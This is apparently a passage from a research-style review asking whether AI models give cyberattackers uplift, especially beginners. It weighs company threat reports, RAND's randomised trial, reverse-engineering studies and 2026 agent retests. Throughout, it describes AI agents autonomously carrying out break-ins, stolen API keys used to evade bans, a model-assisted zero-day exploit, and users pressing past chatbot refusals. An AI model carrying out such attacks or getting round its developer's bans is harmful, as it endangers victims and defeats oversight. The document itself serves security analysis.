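Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI making "low-level" hacktivists as capable as well-resourced hacking groups, but it doesn't say what this person could do before using Claude. They had built their own scanner to find stolen access to AI models, which might mean they could already program, but they might also have built it with a model, using an ordinary account. The case is very different evidence depending on whether the hacktivist was a beginner or a professional programmer with strong political views.

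None of the people in these cases is a documented beginner, but the cases do support the narrower claim that one person or a small group with some training can now do work that recently took a larger team. Anthropic writes that even a year earlier, such campaigns would have required many skilled operators. That is believable for the hacktivist, who ran break-ins and built a large piece of software alone within a few months. However, Anthropic's claim doesn't address whether an attack needs any skilled people, which is the subject of the heading.

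Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. These criteria don't include whether the person could have attacked anyone without AI, so it is easy to confuse helping a capable attacker do more with enabling someone who couldn't attack before. Anthropic would report the same 14 victims whether the hacktivist would have broken into two organisations without Claude or none. In the first case AI increased the scale of the campaign, while in the second it gave them the ability to hack.

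The hacktivist and at least one other criminal also got help from public frameworks such as PentAGI, which organise AI agents to carry out the stages of a break-in. Anyone can download such a framework, and like a virus kit, it contains decisions that an expert has already made. It could therefore supply some of the judgement that a beginner lacks, which makes it a better argument for an entry effect than most of the individual cases. But so far the examples involve people who have experience or whose experience is unknown.

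Humans also kept the decisions that mattered most to them. They chose the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to make money. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

### Google's findings

Google's threat reports have changed emphasis from one edition to the next. The November 2025 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* said that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were deploying new kinds of malware that use AI while running. The February 2026 edition again mostly described productivity gains, in studying targets, deceiving people and developing malware. The May 2026 edition described a shift towards "industrial-scale" use, but added that attackers, like other users, most often asked for help with research and troubleshooting.

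In the May edition, Google reports that it had for the first time found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw before the software's maker knows about it. This one let someone with a valid password skip the second step of logging in to a popular tool for managing computers. Well-known criminals were planning to use it on many victims. Google warned the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

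Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it doesn't think the model was its own, Gemini. The exploit script was written in the style of a textbook, with many explanatory notes and a severity rating that appears to be invented. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but they are weaker evidence about who found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google also argues that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, which language models are good at spotting and traditional scanning tools tend to miss, but human experts can spot such mistakes too.

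Either way, the case provides little evidence about beginners. Google describes the people involved as prominent criminals who had joined forces for a large operation. AI may have given them an exploit they would not otherwise have had, but they already knew how to use one.

Most of the other users described in the May edition belong to state-backed groups. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google thinks the resulting collection would have been impractical to manage without AI. This is a gain in scale, perhaps a large one. Google also writes that AI lowers the barrier to entry for complex operations, but its example is attackers' research into companies' staff and equipment, not someone who previously couldn't carry out an attack.

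### OpenAI's and Microsoft's findings

OpenAI has made the most modest claims. Its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and did not gain novel offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. CyberScoop quotes a similar passage, in which OpenAI says the people it banned were adding AI to their existing ways of working instead of designing new ones around it.

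The malware cases from that year mostly fit this description. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes users who appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups and wanted help with a program for controlling other people's computers and with tools for stealing passwords. OpenAI also banned Korean-language users who asked for help with malware and whose activity overlapped with a campaign against foreign embassies in South Korea. A third set of users, apparently working for Chinese intelligence, used ChatGPT for deceptive e-mails and scripts (OpenAI, 2025).

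OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (June 2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware author who used ChatGPT to refine Windows malware, fix code in several programming languages and set up the servers that controlled the malware. OpenAI reported that this person showed knowledge of how Windows works internally and took some care to avoid discovery. Like the Russian-speaking developer in Anthropic's August 2025 report, the malware author seems to have used a model to save time.

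OpenAI's judgement may simply be older than Anthropic's, since these malware cases date from before coding agents spread on criminal forums in early 2026. Several of its later reports cover other kinds of misuse. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) are of scams and influence operations, and *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a scam operation in Cambodia. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), from October, covers a report on propaganda. In a separate action plan on cybersecurity, OpenAI lists faster malware development among the current threats and warns that attackers don't need the most advanced models to do real harm.

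Microsoft's most relevant recent work concerns the Russian group that Anthropic investigated. The group took over systems that run hotel WiFi and used them to send malware to guests. Anthropic notes that Microsoft's threat researchers had published a report on this method in July 2026, calling it CaptiveCrunch. That report corroborates the method of attack without depending on Claude's records, but it doesn't establish how much time Claude saved the group or whether the group could have done the same without Claude.

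The companies therefore agree about productivity, but they make different larger claims based on different events. Google bases its claim mainly on one exploit and a few programs that query a model while running. Anthropic bases its claim on how much a few people accomplished. OpenAI did not see a comparable change in 2025, when the available models were weaker.

### Stolen access to commercial models

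Many of the attackers in Anthropic's September report used Claude through stolen API keys. An API key is a long password that lets a program use a company's model, with the cost charged to the key's owner. Programmers sometimes accidentally leave keys in public code, apps or websites, where criminals search for them. The hacktivist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. ShinyHunters affiliates stole keys during several break-ins and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

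Some criminals have started to attack AI companies to steal their keys. A Russian-speaking hacker who had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms stole keys from one AI company, then targeted about thirty more in four days. The hacker tried and failed to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says all the stolen keys came from its customers and that nobody in these cases broke into its own systems.

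Criminals also sell stolen keys to models through brokers, and some resellers offer Claude at a discount. One group that claimed to sell discounted Claude passed customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic logins. Google describes a related business that registers accounts automatically and exploits free trials to give people anonymous access to the better models.

Someone who steals a key gets much the same Claude as a paying customer, but at someone else's expense and under someone else's name. Stolen keys affect uplift mainly by letting people keep using a model after its developer has banned them. Stealing keys takes some skill, but buying one from a reseller takes very little, so beginners could use them too. A stolen key also gives a criminal much of the anonymity of an open-weight model without the need for expensive hardware.

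Stolen access also makes threat reports harder to interpret. Guru and colleagues count accounts and often call them "actors", but one person may use several accounts, so the 832 accounts could represent fewer than 832 people. The owner of a stolen key and the thief may also use it at the same time. A person's skill is harder to judge when their requests are spread over many keys or mixed with the legitimate work of a company's programmers.

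### What the companies cannot see

A threat report can only describe users the company has caught. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Ben Nimmo as saying that because attackers use several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of how they use any one. Someone might plan an attack with ChatGPT, write the code with Claude and fix it with an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Each company would then see only the part it helped with, and might overestimate or underestimate what the person could do alone.

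It is unclear whether the published cases leave out more beginners or more experts. A beginner who asks bluntly for a virus is easy to notice, while an expert can ask for small pieces of code that look harmless, so beginners are probably overrepresented among banned accounts. But companies tend to write about impressive operations and seldom about a beginner whose malware failed, so beginners may be rare in published reports even if they are common in the companies' records.

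The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem, and better detection would not solve it. Anthropic could better estimate what the hacktivist would have done without Claude by looking at that person's first few conversations. It could also compare people's activity before and after they gained access to a stronger model, but the published cases include little evidence of either kind.

The companies also have reasons to make the misuse look more or less serious. A developer that uncovers dangerous hackers shows that its model is powerful and its investigators are alert. Alarming reports also supported Anthropic's case for sharing its strongest model with selected organisations so that they could improve their security. But a developer that finds only known techniques can reassure customers and regulators that its product is not making matters worse, and OpenAI benefits in this way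 from its statement that its models gave attackers nothing novel.

The developers also admit some things that go against these interests. Anthropic concedes that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk scores, and that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. Google reports that criminals used somebody else's model for the zero-day exploit, but it also describes state-backed groups using its own model, Gemini.

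### The absence of worm authors

As far as the companies report, no user in these cases built a worm. Guru and colleagues describe a hypothetical inexperienced user who is experimenting with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that could spread by itself. They use the example to explain why the risk score adds its parts together instead of multiplying them, since multiplying would give someone with no harmful intent a score of zero. Anthropic evidently thinks such an accident is possible, but it has not reported one.

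Some of the operations looked a little like worms from the victim's side. When the Chinese-speaking group broke into a network, Claude collected passwords on one computer and used them to get into the next, as a worm might. But Claude, the program making the decisions, did not copy itself to each new machine. The group ran it through accounts that Anthropic could ban, and a ban would stop that part of the attack, whereas a worm keeps spreading without its author.

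The absence of worms from these reports is only weak evidence that nobody tried to build one. ATT&CK lists individual techniques, and a worm combines several of them, so Guru and colleagues could have counted a worm's author among the 560 people developing malware without mentioning worms. Spies and extortionists also have reasons to avoid worms, which are hard to control and attract attention. Google discusses TeamPCP, a criminal group that attacks widely used software libraries, but as a threat to AI systems.

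Google reports on an Android program called PROMPTSPY, discovered by the security company ESET, that sends Gemini a description of what is on the victim's screen and receives instructions on where to tap. Making a worm run on unfamiliar machines is difficult, and a model could in principle help it adapt in the same way. Google does not describe PROMPTSPY as spreading by itself, and the program depends on a service that Google controls. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it, but the program was designed to let its operators supply new keys.

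## A randomised trial of AI help with hacking tasks

A randomised trial has a comparison group, which threat reports lack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, commissioned RAND to run one on hacking. The trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), mostly found no statistically significant improvement from AI help in people's ability to complete a whole attack. Novices seemed to gain more than participants with a technical background, but the evidence for this is weak.

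Neither RAND nor the Institute sells security products or language models, so they have less reason to exaggerate than most of the companies that publish on AI and malware.

### How the trial worked

Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted RAND's hacking challenges. Half of them, chosen at random, could use AI and half could not. Aguirre and colleagues also sorted participants into tiers by skill. They were interested in people less skilled than expert attackers, so they compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

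The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a person breaks into a deliberately vulnerable practice system and proves it by finding a hidden string of text. They covered network operations, operating system weaknesses, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Three were complete attack chains that varied in difficulty, with questions to answer along the way.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots. The chatbots could explain steps or suggest commands, but participants had to carry out the attack themselves. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sonnet 3.7 was about six months older than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, so an average across all the models could understate the effect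 of the strongest ones. The results are for 2025 chatbots, and AI agents did far better when RAND gave them the same challenges in 2026.

### Who completed the attack chains

On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed with or without AI. This is good evidence that a 2025 chatbot did not turn most people into competent attackers within eight hours. But so few people succeeded that these results cannot show whether AI helped a little.

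On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that novices gain more, and note that other studies also found that AI narrows skill gaps.

If the true effect is 18 points and nobody failed because of AI, then 18 in every 100 novices could complete the attack in the time allowed only because they had a chatbot. This is an entry effect under a time limit, and some of the 18 might have succeeded without AI if they could have continued the next day.

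The 5-point gain for technical participants does not necessarily mean that AI was less useful to them. If 90% of a group can already complete a task, AI can add at most 10 points, and a rise to 95% would halve the number of failures.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A difference that fails this test could be real or due to luck.

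In a hypothetical trial, 30 novices have AI and 30 don't, and 30% of the first group and 12% of the second complete a task. The uplift is 18 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the result, is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 30 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 30), or about 10 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly −2 to +38 points.

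The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. The best estimate is still an uplift of 18 points, and an uplift of 36 points would fit the data as well as no uplift. With 50 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about +2 to +34, and the same 18-point uplift would be significant.

A trial with 30 people per group would miss a true effect of this size more than half the time. Researchers would need about 76 novices in each group, or 152 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. RAND's trial had 157 participants, and only some were novices.

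It is even harder to show that novices gain more than other people. Suppose the invented trial also has 60 technical participants, and AI raises their completion rate from 60% to 65%. The novices' gain is 13 points larger, but the interval around that difference runs from about −19 to +45 points, so the trial could easily have come out the other way by chance.

Researchers need another kind of test to show that AI makes no important difference. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) write in *Humans vs. Machines* that "a difference test cannot show that two groups are the same". When they compared people and AI agents, they chose a margin of one point on a seven-point scale and tested whether they could rule out a larger deficit. This approach could not rule out an uplift of even 30 points in the invented example.

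Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers avoid enabling "new would-be attackers", meaning people whom AI could help to start hacking. They do not treat their results as proof that AI is harmless.

### Timing only the people who finished

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither figure is statistically significant. Both also leave out everyone who failed, a problem that more participants would not fix. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but the people who finish with AI may be quite different from those who finish without it.

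In a hypothetical trial with ten novices per group, two people finish without AI, in three and five hours, for an average of four. With AI, two people of similar skill finish in two and three hours, and four weaker ones, who would otherwise have failed, finish in seven hours each. The average rises to 5.5 hours, so AI appears to slow people down even though it helped all six.

The error can also make AI look more helpful than it is. Suppose three people finish without AI, in two, four and six hours. With AI, the fastest again takes two hours, while the other two follow bad advice and never finish. The average time among those who finish falls from four hours to two, so AI appears to double people's speed, although it made nobody faster and left two people worse off.

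RAND's novices completed the easiest chain more often with AI. This is closer to the first example, so the ratio of 2.2 might understate how much time AI saved them. But few people finished the harder chains, and one or two unusually quick participants could change such a ratio a lot. A better measure would be the share of each group that had finished after one hour, two hours and so on, because it also counts the people who failed.

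### Help with the first steps, and refusals

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave novices some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance on every step.

Help with getting started could matter a lot outside a trial, because someone who would otherwise have quit in frustration might carry on. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. Their finding fits the chat logs that Cisco Talos collected, in which unskilled attackers got simple malicious programs to work and then struggled to improve them.

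The pattern could appear even if the chatbots were just as useful for later steps. Suppose AI helps some weak novices get past the first questions, while weak novices without AI drop out. The AI group would then have a larger share of weak novices among those who reach the later questions. If both groups do equally well on those questions, AI may still be helping, because the weaker group would probably have done worse without it.

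Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues report that refusals made participants less efficient. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with safeguards in place, and an equally capable model that never refused would probably have helped more. However, a criminal who keeps asking a commercial chatbot for help with break-ins risks losing the account.

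### Novices and experts in reverse engineering

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer advantage for less experienced people. The study looked at reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program does without seeing its source code. Security analysts reverse engineer malware to understand it, and attackers reverse engineer software to find flaws. The 48 participants, half self-described novices and half self-described experts, each analysed two practice programs, with help from a language model on one of them, chosen at random.

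Participants wrote an explanation of how to access a secret file in each program. The researchers scored the explanation out of eight and divided the score by the minutes spent. Novices averaged 0.04 points a minute without a model and 0.07 with one. The increase, calculated from the unrounded averages, was about 98% and statistically significant (p = 0.03). Experts improved slightly, but not significantly.

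Basque and colleagues counted everyone who made a valid attempt, so they avoided the problem of timing only those who finished. But their measure, points per minute, can reward fast partial work over a complete solution, even though a malware author usually needs the whole program to work. Someone who scores three points in 30 minutes earns 0.10 points a minute, more than the 0.08 earned by someone who solves the whole problem in 100 minutes.

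The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the novices' rate without a model. The 98% rise depends on the lower figure, but another passage gives the rate as 0.06, which would make the rise to 0.07 only about 17%. The 0.06 may be mislabelled, since it is close to the average of the novices' rates with and without a model.

Basque and colleagues also claim that novices with a model reached expert levels, because they found no significant difference between the two groups' rates. Eight months later, Doria and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the earlier paper, warned against this inference. With 24 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real gap. The claim that models do not affect experts' rates has the same weakness.

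These "novices" had two years' experience of reverse engineering on average, and the researchers had looked for people who already used language models for it. Some were students who had taken courses in malware analysis. As a group, they may have had more in common with RAND's technical participants than with its novices. Together, the studies suggest that a model helps beginners more than people with some training, and helps those people more than experts. But neither study covers the whole range of skill, and only the second found a significant gain for the less skilled group.

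Novices may have gained more because the models were good at recognising standard methods of encoding and encryption, which experienced analysts often know by sight. One novice was "kinda mind blown" that a model identified two of these methods almost instantly. Experts also got through several of the standard parts much faster with a model, but spent longer on some of the parts unique to the program.

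The models were much worse at finding vulnerabilities. Three participants reported a flaw that did not exist because a model had suggested it, and people who used the vulnerability-finding feature more tended to score lower. The paper reports misunderstandings in 20 of the 96 explanations, and half of those came from people working without a model. This does not support the summary by EURECOM, a French research institute that took part in the study, which says that AI suggestions led participants to pursue false ideas in about 20% of sessions.

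Participants used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now very old. In October 2026, Doria and colleagues gave the same two programs to AI agents built on nine newer models, with no human analyst. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 all passed the one-point test against the ten best human performers on each program, and worked about four to seven times faster. The other six did much worse or were less consistent. Kimi K3 is open-weight, though it needs far more powerful hardware than most people own.

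A novice with one of these agents could hand over the whole analysis instead of asking for help with parts of it, so the skill gap that Basque and colleagues measured may matter less now. But both programs were small, and their makers had not disguised the code, as malware authors often do. Understanding a program is also easier to do without expertise than deciding what to build, which VoidLink's developer did not delegate.

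### Other comparisons of beginners and experts

Meta had run a test on its own employees two years earlier. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes 62 volunteers, 31 of them experts in attacking computer systems and 31 with technical jobs but no such expertise. They spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge in which they could also use Meta's Llama 3 model. The researchers recorded how far each person got and how long each stage took.

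The comparison is realistic because an attacker without AI could still use a search engine. One weakness is that everyone used the model second. People may do better in the second hour because they have practised, or worse because they are tired, and the trial cannot separate these effects from the model's. Meta's "novices" worked in technology, so they too were a poor substitute for people who have never programmed.

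A much larger set of results comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest run by the hacking-practice company Hack The Box. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. It adds that the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports almost the opposite pattern in the same contest, with large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones.

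The contest results cannot establish which account is right. Teams chose whether to enter with AI, so the 27-point gap may partly reflect other differences between the teams that did and those that didn't. A team's rank also doesn't reliably show how much its members knew beforehand, because a low-ranked team could consist of beginners or of experts who stopped after an hour.

### What the trial tasks leave out

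Some features of RAND's trial probably made attacks look easier than they are. The practice systems were passive, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should include defenders who can detect an attack and respond. Participants knew that each challenge had a solution, and the questions gave them some idea of what to do next. A criminal has to choose a target, which may have no useful weakness, and then make money from the break-in without getting caught.

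Other features of the trial could make AI look less useful than it is. Eight hours is a short time for a beginner, while the criminals in Anthropic's reports ran campaigns lasting weeks. Volunteers may also give up sooner than people who expect to profit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological risks, warns that incentives can greatly affect performance in uplift trials. It also warns that people in the group without AI may secretly use a chatbot or hear about the task from someone who did. If a quarter of that group got the full benefit of AI, a true uplift of 18 points would appear as 13.5.

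Trials in biology show how much the choice of task can matter. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier trials on biological, chemical and similar risks. In one, done entirely on computers, AI made novices about four times as accurate. In another, 153 novices did practical work in a laboratory, and AI made no significant difference to whether they finished. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the AI group completed that work, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. Those percentages represent only about four and five people, so the trial had the same problem as RAND's harder chains.

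Practice hacking tasks resemble real hacking more closely than a quiz resembles laboratory work, because both the tasks and real hacking happen on a computer. They are less like writing a worm. In RAND's tasks, a person sees each error and tries something else, whereas a worm has to handle errors on its own. Someone could complete all three attack chains without being able to write a worm that can do this. Someone who couldn't complete any of the chains might still manage to modify a leaked worm with a chatbot's help and release it.

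### No known trial on writing worms

RAND and Meta tested break-ins, and Basque and colleagues tested the ability to understand existing programs. None of them describes asking anyone to write self-propagating code. No public trial is known to have asked people to write a worm or any other malware. An AI developer may have run one privately, or described one in the technical documents it publishes with new models.

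Such a trial would be risky because every participant who succeeded would know how to make a worm, and a mistake could release one. Researchers could reduce the risk of a release by keeping the work on a sealed network, but participants would still leave knowing how to make a worm.

They would also have to decide what the group without AI could use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define human uplift studies as measuring how AI changes people's performance relative to a status quo. For worms, the status quo includes virus kits and Mirai's published source code. The most useful trial would therefore give both groups an old worm and test whether a model helps beginners adapt it to current machines.

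## The same tasks given to AI agents in 2026

The chatbots in RAND's trial were already out of date when the results came out in May 2026. A month later, Sperisen and colleagues reported giving the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, including the harder attack chains, which almost nobody in the trial had finished in eight hours with a chatbot. The whole set cost less than $20 in usage fees.

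The researchers gave the agent plain instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process hung. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that neither novices nor technical participants could carry out in 2025, which would mean that the trial's main finding was out of date in less than a year.

The time and cost figures may slightly understate what the tasks require, because at least one attempt did not start from scratch. In that attempt, a model came across a practice system that a different model had already partly broken into, and it used that progress to save time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about real attacks, where an agent could exploit an earlier break-in that nobody had fully cleaned up.

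### Advice and delegation

In the trial, a volunteer typed a question, read the chatbot's answer, ran the suggested command, looked at the result and decided what to ask next. A beginner could go wrong at any of these steps, for example by misreading an error message or giving up. With Claude Code, the user only has to supply a goal and permission to pursue it. The agent then runs the command, reads the error and tries something else without waiting for the user. The trial's chatbots mostly helped novices with the first steps, while the agent carried out the whole attack.

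The models, the way of using them and the people using them all changed between the two studies, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from delegating the tasks to agents. Agents capable of hacking already existed during the trial. In November 2025, while RAND's volunteers were still using chatbots, Anthropic disrupted the espionage campaign in which state-backed hackers had used Claude Code to attack targets around the world. Some of the improvement may therefore have been available in 2025 to anyone who chose an agent over a chatbot. RAND could check this by running Claude Code with one of the trial's older models, or by giving volunteers Opus 4.6 as a chatbot.

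Delegation also changes what an uplift figure means. In a hypothetical example, 5% of novices and 60% of experts can complete a task alone, and a chatbot raises these rates to 15% and 70%. Each group gains ten points, and the experts stay far ahead. With an agent that completes the task 95% of the time regardless of the user's skill, the uplift is 90 points for novices and 35 for experts. These two figures differ only because the groups had different success rates without help.

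The novices have not learned anything, though, and without the agent their success rate would fall back to 5%. They have gained ability without skill, the distinction in the title of Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026). This is still an entry effect, because the novices can do something they could not do before, and their ignorance does not help their victims. But the effect may not last as long as when people learn to hack from a chatbot, because they keep that knowledge after the company closes their account. Someone who delegates everything has to find another agent, so it matters much more who controls the good ones.

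### Whether a novice could get the same result

No novice took part in the retest. Researchers set up the agent, connected it to the practice systems and knew that every challenge had a solution. They kept security knowledge out of their instructions, which removed the most obvious way they could have helped the agent, but other kinds of knowledge are harder to leave out. A researcher can probably tell whether a process has hung or is just slow, and whether an agent that reports success is wrong. A real beginner might also ask for the wrong thing, which an expert imitating a beginner is unlikely to do.

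These problems are probably small for RAND's challenges. Finding the hidden string proves that an attack has worked, so the user doesn't have to judge the result. A beginner who got stuck could ask a chatbot what to do, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that chatbots can already help people install Claude Code. Their inference is therefore plausible for tasks like these, but weaker for work where the user has to decide what counts as success.

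The retest had no comparison group either, but the original trial is a reasonable substitute for the harder chains. Aguirre and colleagues found that nearly everyone failed those chains with or without a chatbot, so few novices could have finished them unaided. Neither study tested novices working with agents.

Such a trial could be small if the effect is large. RAND's 157 participants were too few to reliably detect an uplift of 18 points. But if nine of ten novices with an agent finished a chain and only one of ten without an agent did, luck alone would produce a gap that large about once in 900 trials.

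The closest thing to such a trial is the NeuroGrid hacking contest, in which teams chose whether to use agents. Accounts differ on whether agents helped the less skilled teams, and the technology news site IT Brief New Zealand reported that those teams did worse. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues found that code written by mid-2025 models helped novices get further with simple attacks than the internet alone did.

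Some unskilled criminals have already used coding agents, but those in Cisco Talos' chat logs got weaker results than RAND's researchers. Anthropic also found that its most dangerous users stood out for the software they built around the model to link the stages of an attack. The researchers at RAND did not need such software, which suggests that expertise still matters for work harder than RAND's challenges.

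The practice systems also had nobody monitoring them, so an agent faced no consequences for conspicuous activity, whereas a company might notice the intruder and cut off its access. Sperisen and colleagues limit their firmest prediction about novices to unpatched systems, meaning those whose owners have not installed available security fixes. They write that a script kiddie once needed code from a more skilled programmer to exploit even a known flaw, and that Claude Code can now write that code on demand. The prediction is fairly safe, since an owner who neglects updates may well neglect monitoring too.

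### How far the result applies to worms

The lack of defenders matters less for worms than for most attacks. Mirai spread among routers and cameras that hardly anyone monitored. A worm needs many weak machines, and RAND's retest suggests that an agent can break into such machines. Defenders do respond once an outbreak is under way, as when they filtered out the Kournikova worm, but by then the worm may already have done its damage.

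The lack of a comparison group without AI is a bigger problem for worms, because a beginner can already download a virus kit or Mirai's source code. An agent could still help a beginner a lot if it can update old code, but RAND did not test that.

Most importantly, researchers ran the agent rather than beginners. An agent can learn from each failure in a capture-the-flag challenge, but a worm's author can't learn this way from the machines the worm will reach after its release. The author has to test it beforehand on systems varied enough to resemble those machines, and decide what counts as working. An agent could do much of this, including setting up the test systems, but a beginner might not know to ask for it.

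RAND's researchers were also on hand to deal with hung processes. The retest was therefore easier than a worm's task, since nobody would do this for a worm on a stranger's computer. This does not show that a worm written by Claude would hang, because the problem arose in the agent's own work, not in a finished program. A commercial model might also be more likely to refuse to write a worm than to refuse a practice puzzle.

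The retest is therefore decent evidence that an unskilled person could get help with the part of a worm that breaks into a machine with a known weakness, but it provides little evidence about the other parts.

### Claude Mythos Preview

RAND used models that anyone could pay for. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave access only to selected organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had commissioned RAND's trial, tested it that month. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

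AISI also tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, one of the models that RAND used to solve its challenges, averaged 16. That it got only halfway through this larger network on average suggests that RAND's challenges fall well short of a full break-in at a company. AISI gave the models initial access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

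A newer version of Mythos Preview did better within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, focused on industrial equipment, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

An attacker with a 30% success rate who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If the attempts are independent, ten of them give a 97% chance of at least one success. This assumes that a failed attempt doesn't hurt later ones, which was true in AISI's simulations because setting off an alarm carried no penalty. On a monitored network, the first failure might alert the defenders and spoil the other nine attempts.

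Some evidence comes from defended networks. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test by the consultancy Booz Allen. The test judged models by network records and intrusion sensors instead of by their own accounts of what they had done. When the testers gave Claude Mythos an employee's stolen login, it took administrator control every time. The login was a considerable head start, but the objection that AI has only beaten undefended targets applies less to Mythos than to the models in RAND's retest.

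The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) to see whether Anthropic had exaggerated the model's cyber capabilities. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write an exploit for a flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Even a three-month lead would be a real jump.

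Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos's ability to find flaws. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, as companies with access to Mythos searched their own software. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

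Even so, curl's maintainers said the model raised few false alarms, and the internet company Cloudflare, which also tried it, said much the same. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because the model can often confirm that a flaw is real by building a working exploit. This would save experts time on checking, but it would help beginners more, since they may be unable to check a flaw themselves.

### Restricted access and open-weight models

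A company that runs its own model can choose its customers, filter their requests and ban people who misuse it. These controls work well against someone who depends entirely on an agent, because that person can't attack without an account. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview so that defenders could use it first, and those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

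The head start lasts until somebody publishes an open-weight model of similar ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two leading open-weight models and found that they performed like the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

One of the two, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 similar in hacking ability. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, nine days before RAND published its retest showing what Opus 4.6 could do for a novice. Readers of the retest could therefore already download a model that might do much the same.

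The match was not exact, since GLM-5.2 reached only the level of Opus 4.5, an older model, on AISI's long simulations. RAND's attack chains fall somewhere between those simulations and the shorter tasks. But one long attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 was also less likely to refuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found the model refused none of the hacking tasks it received.

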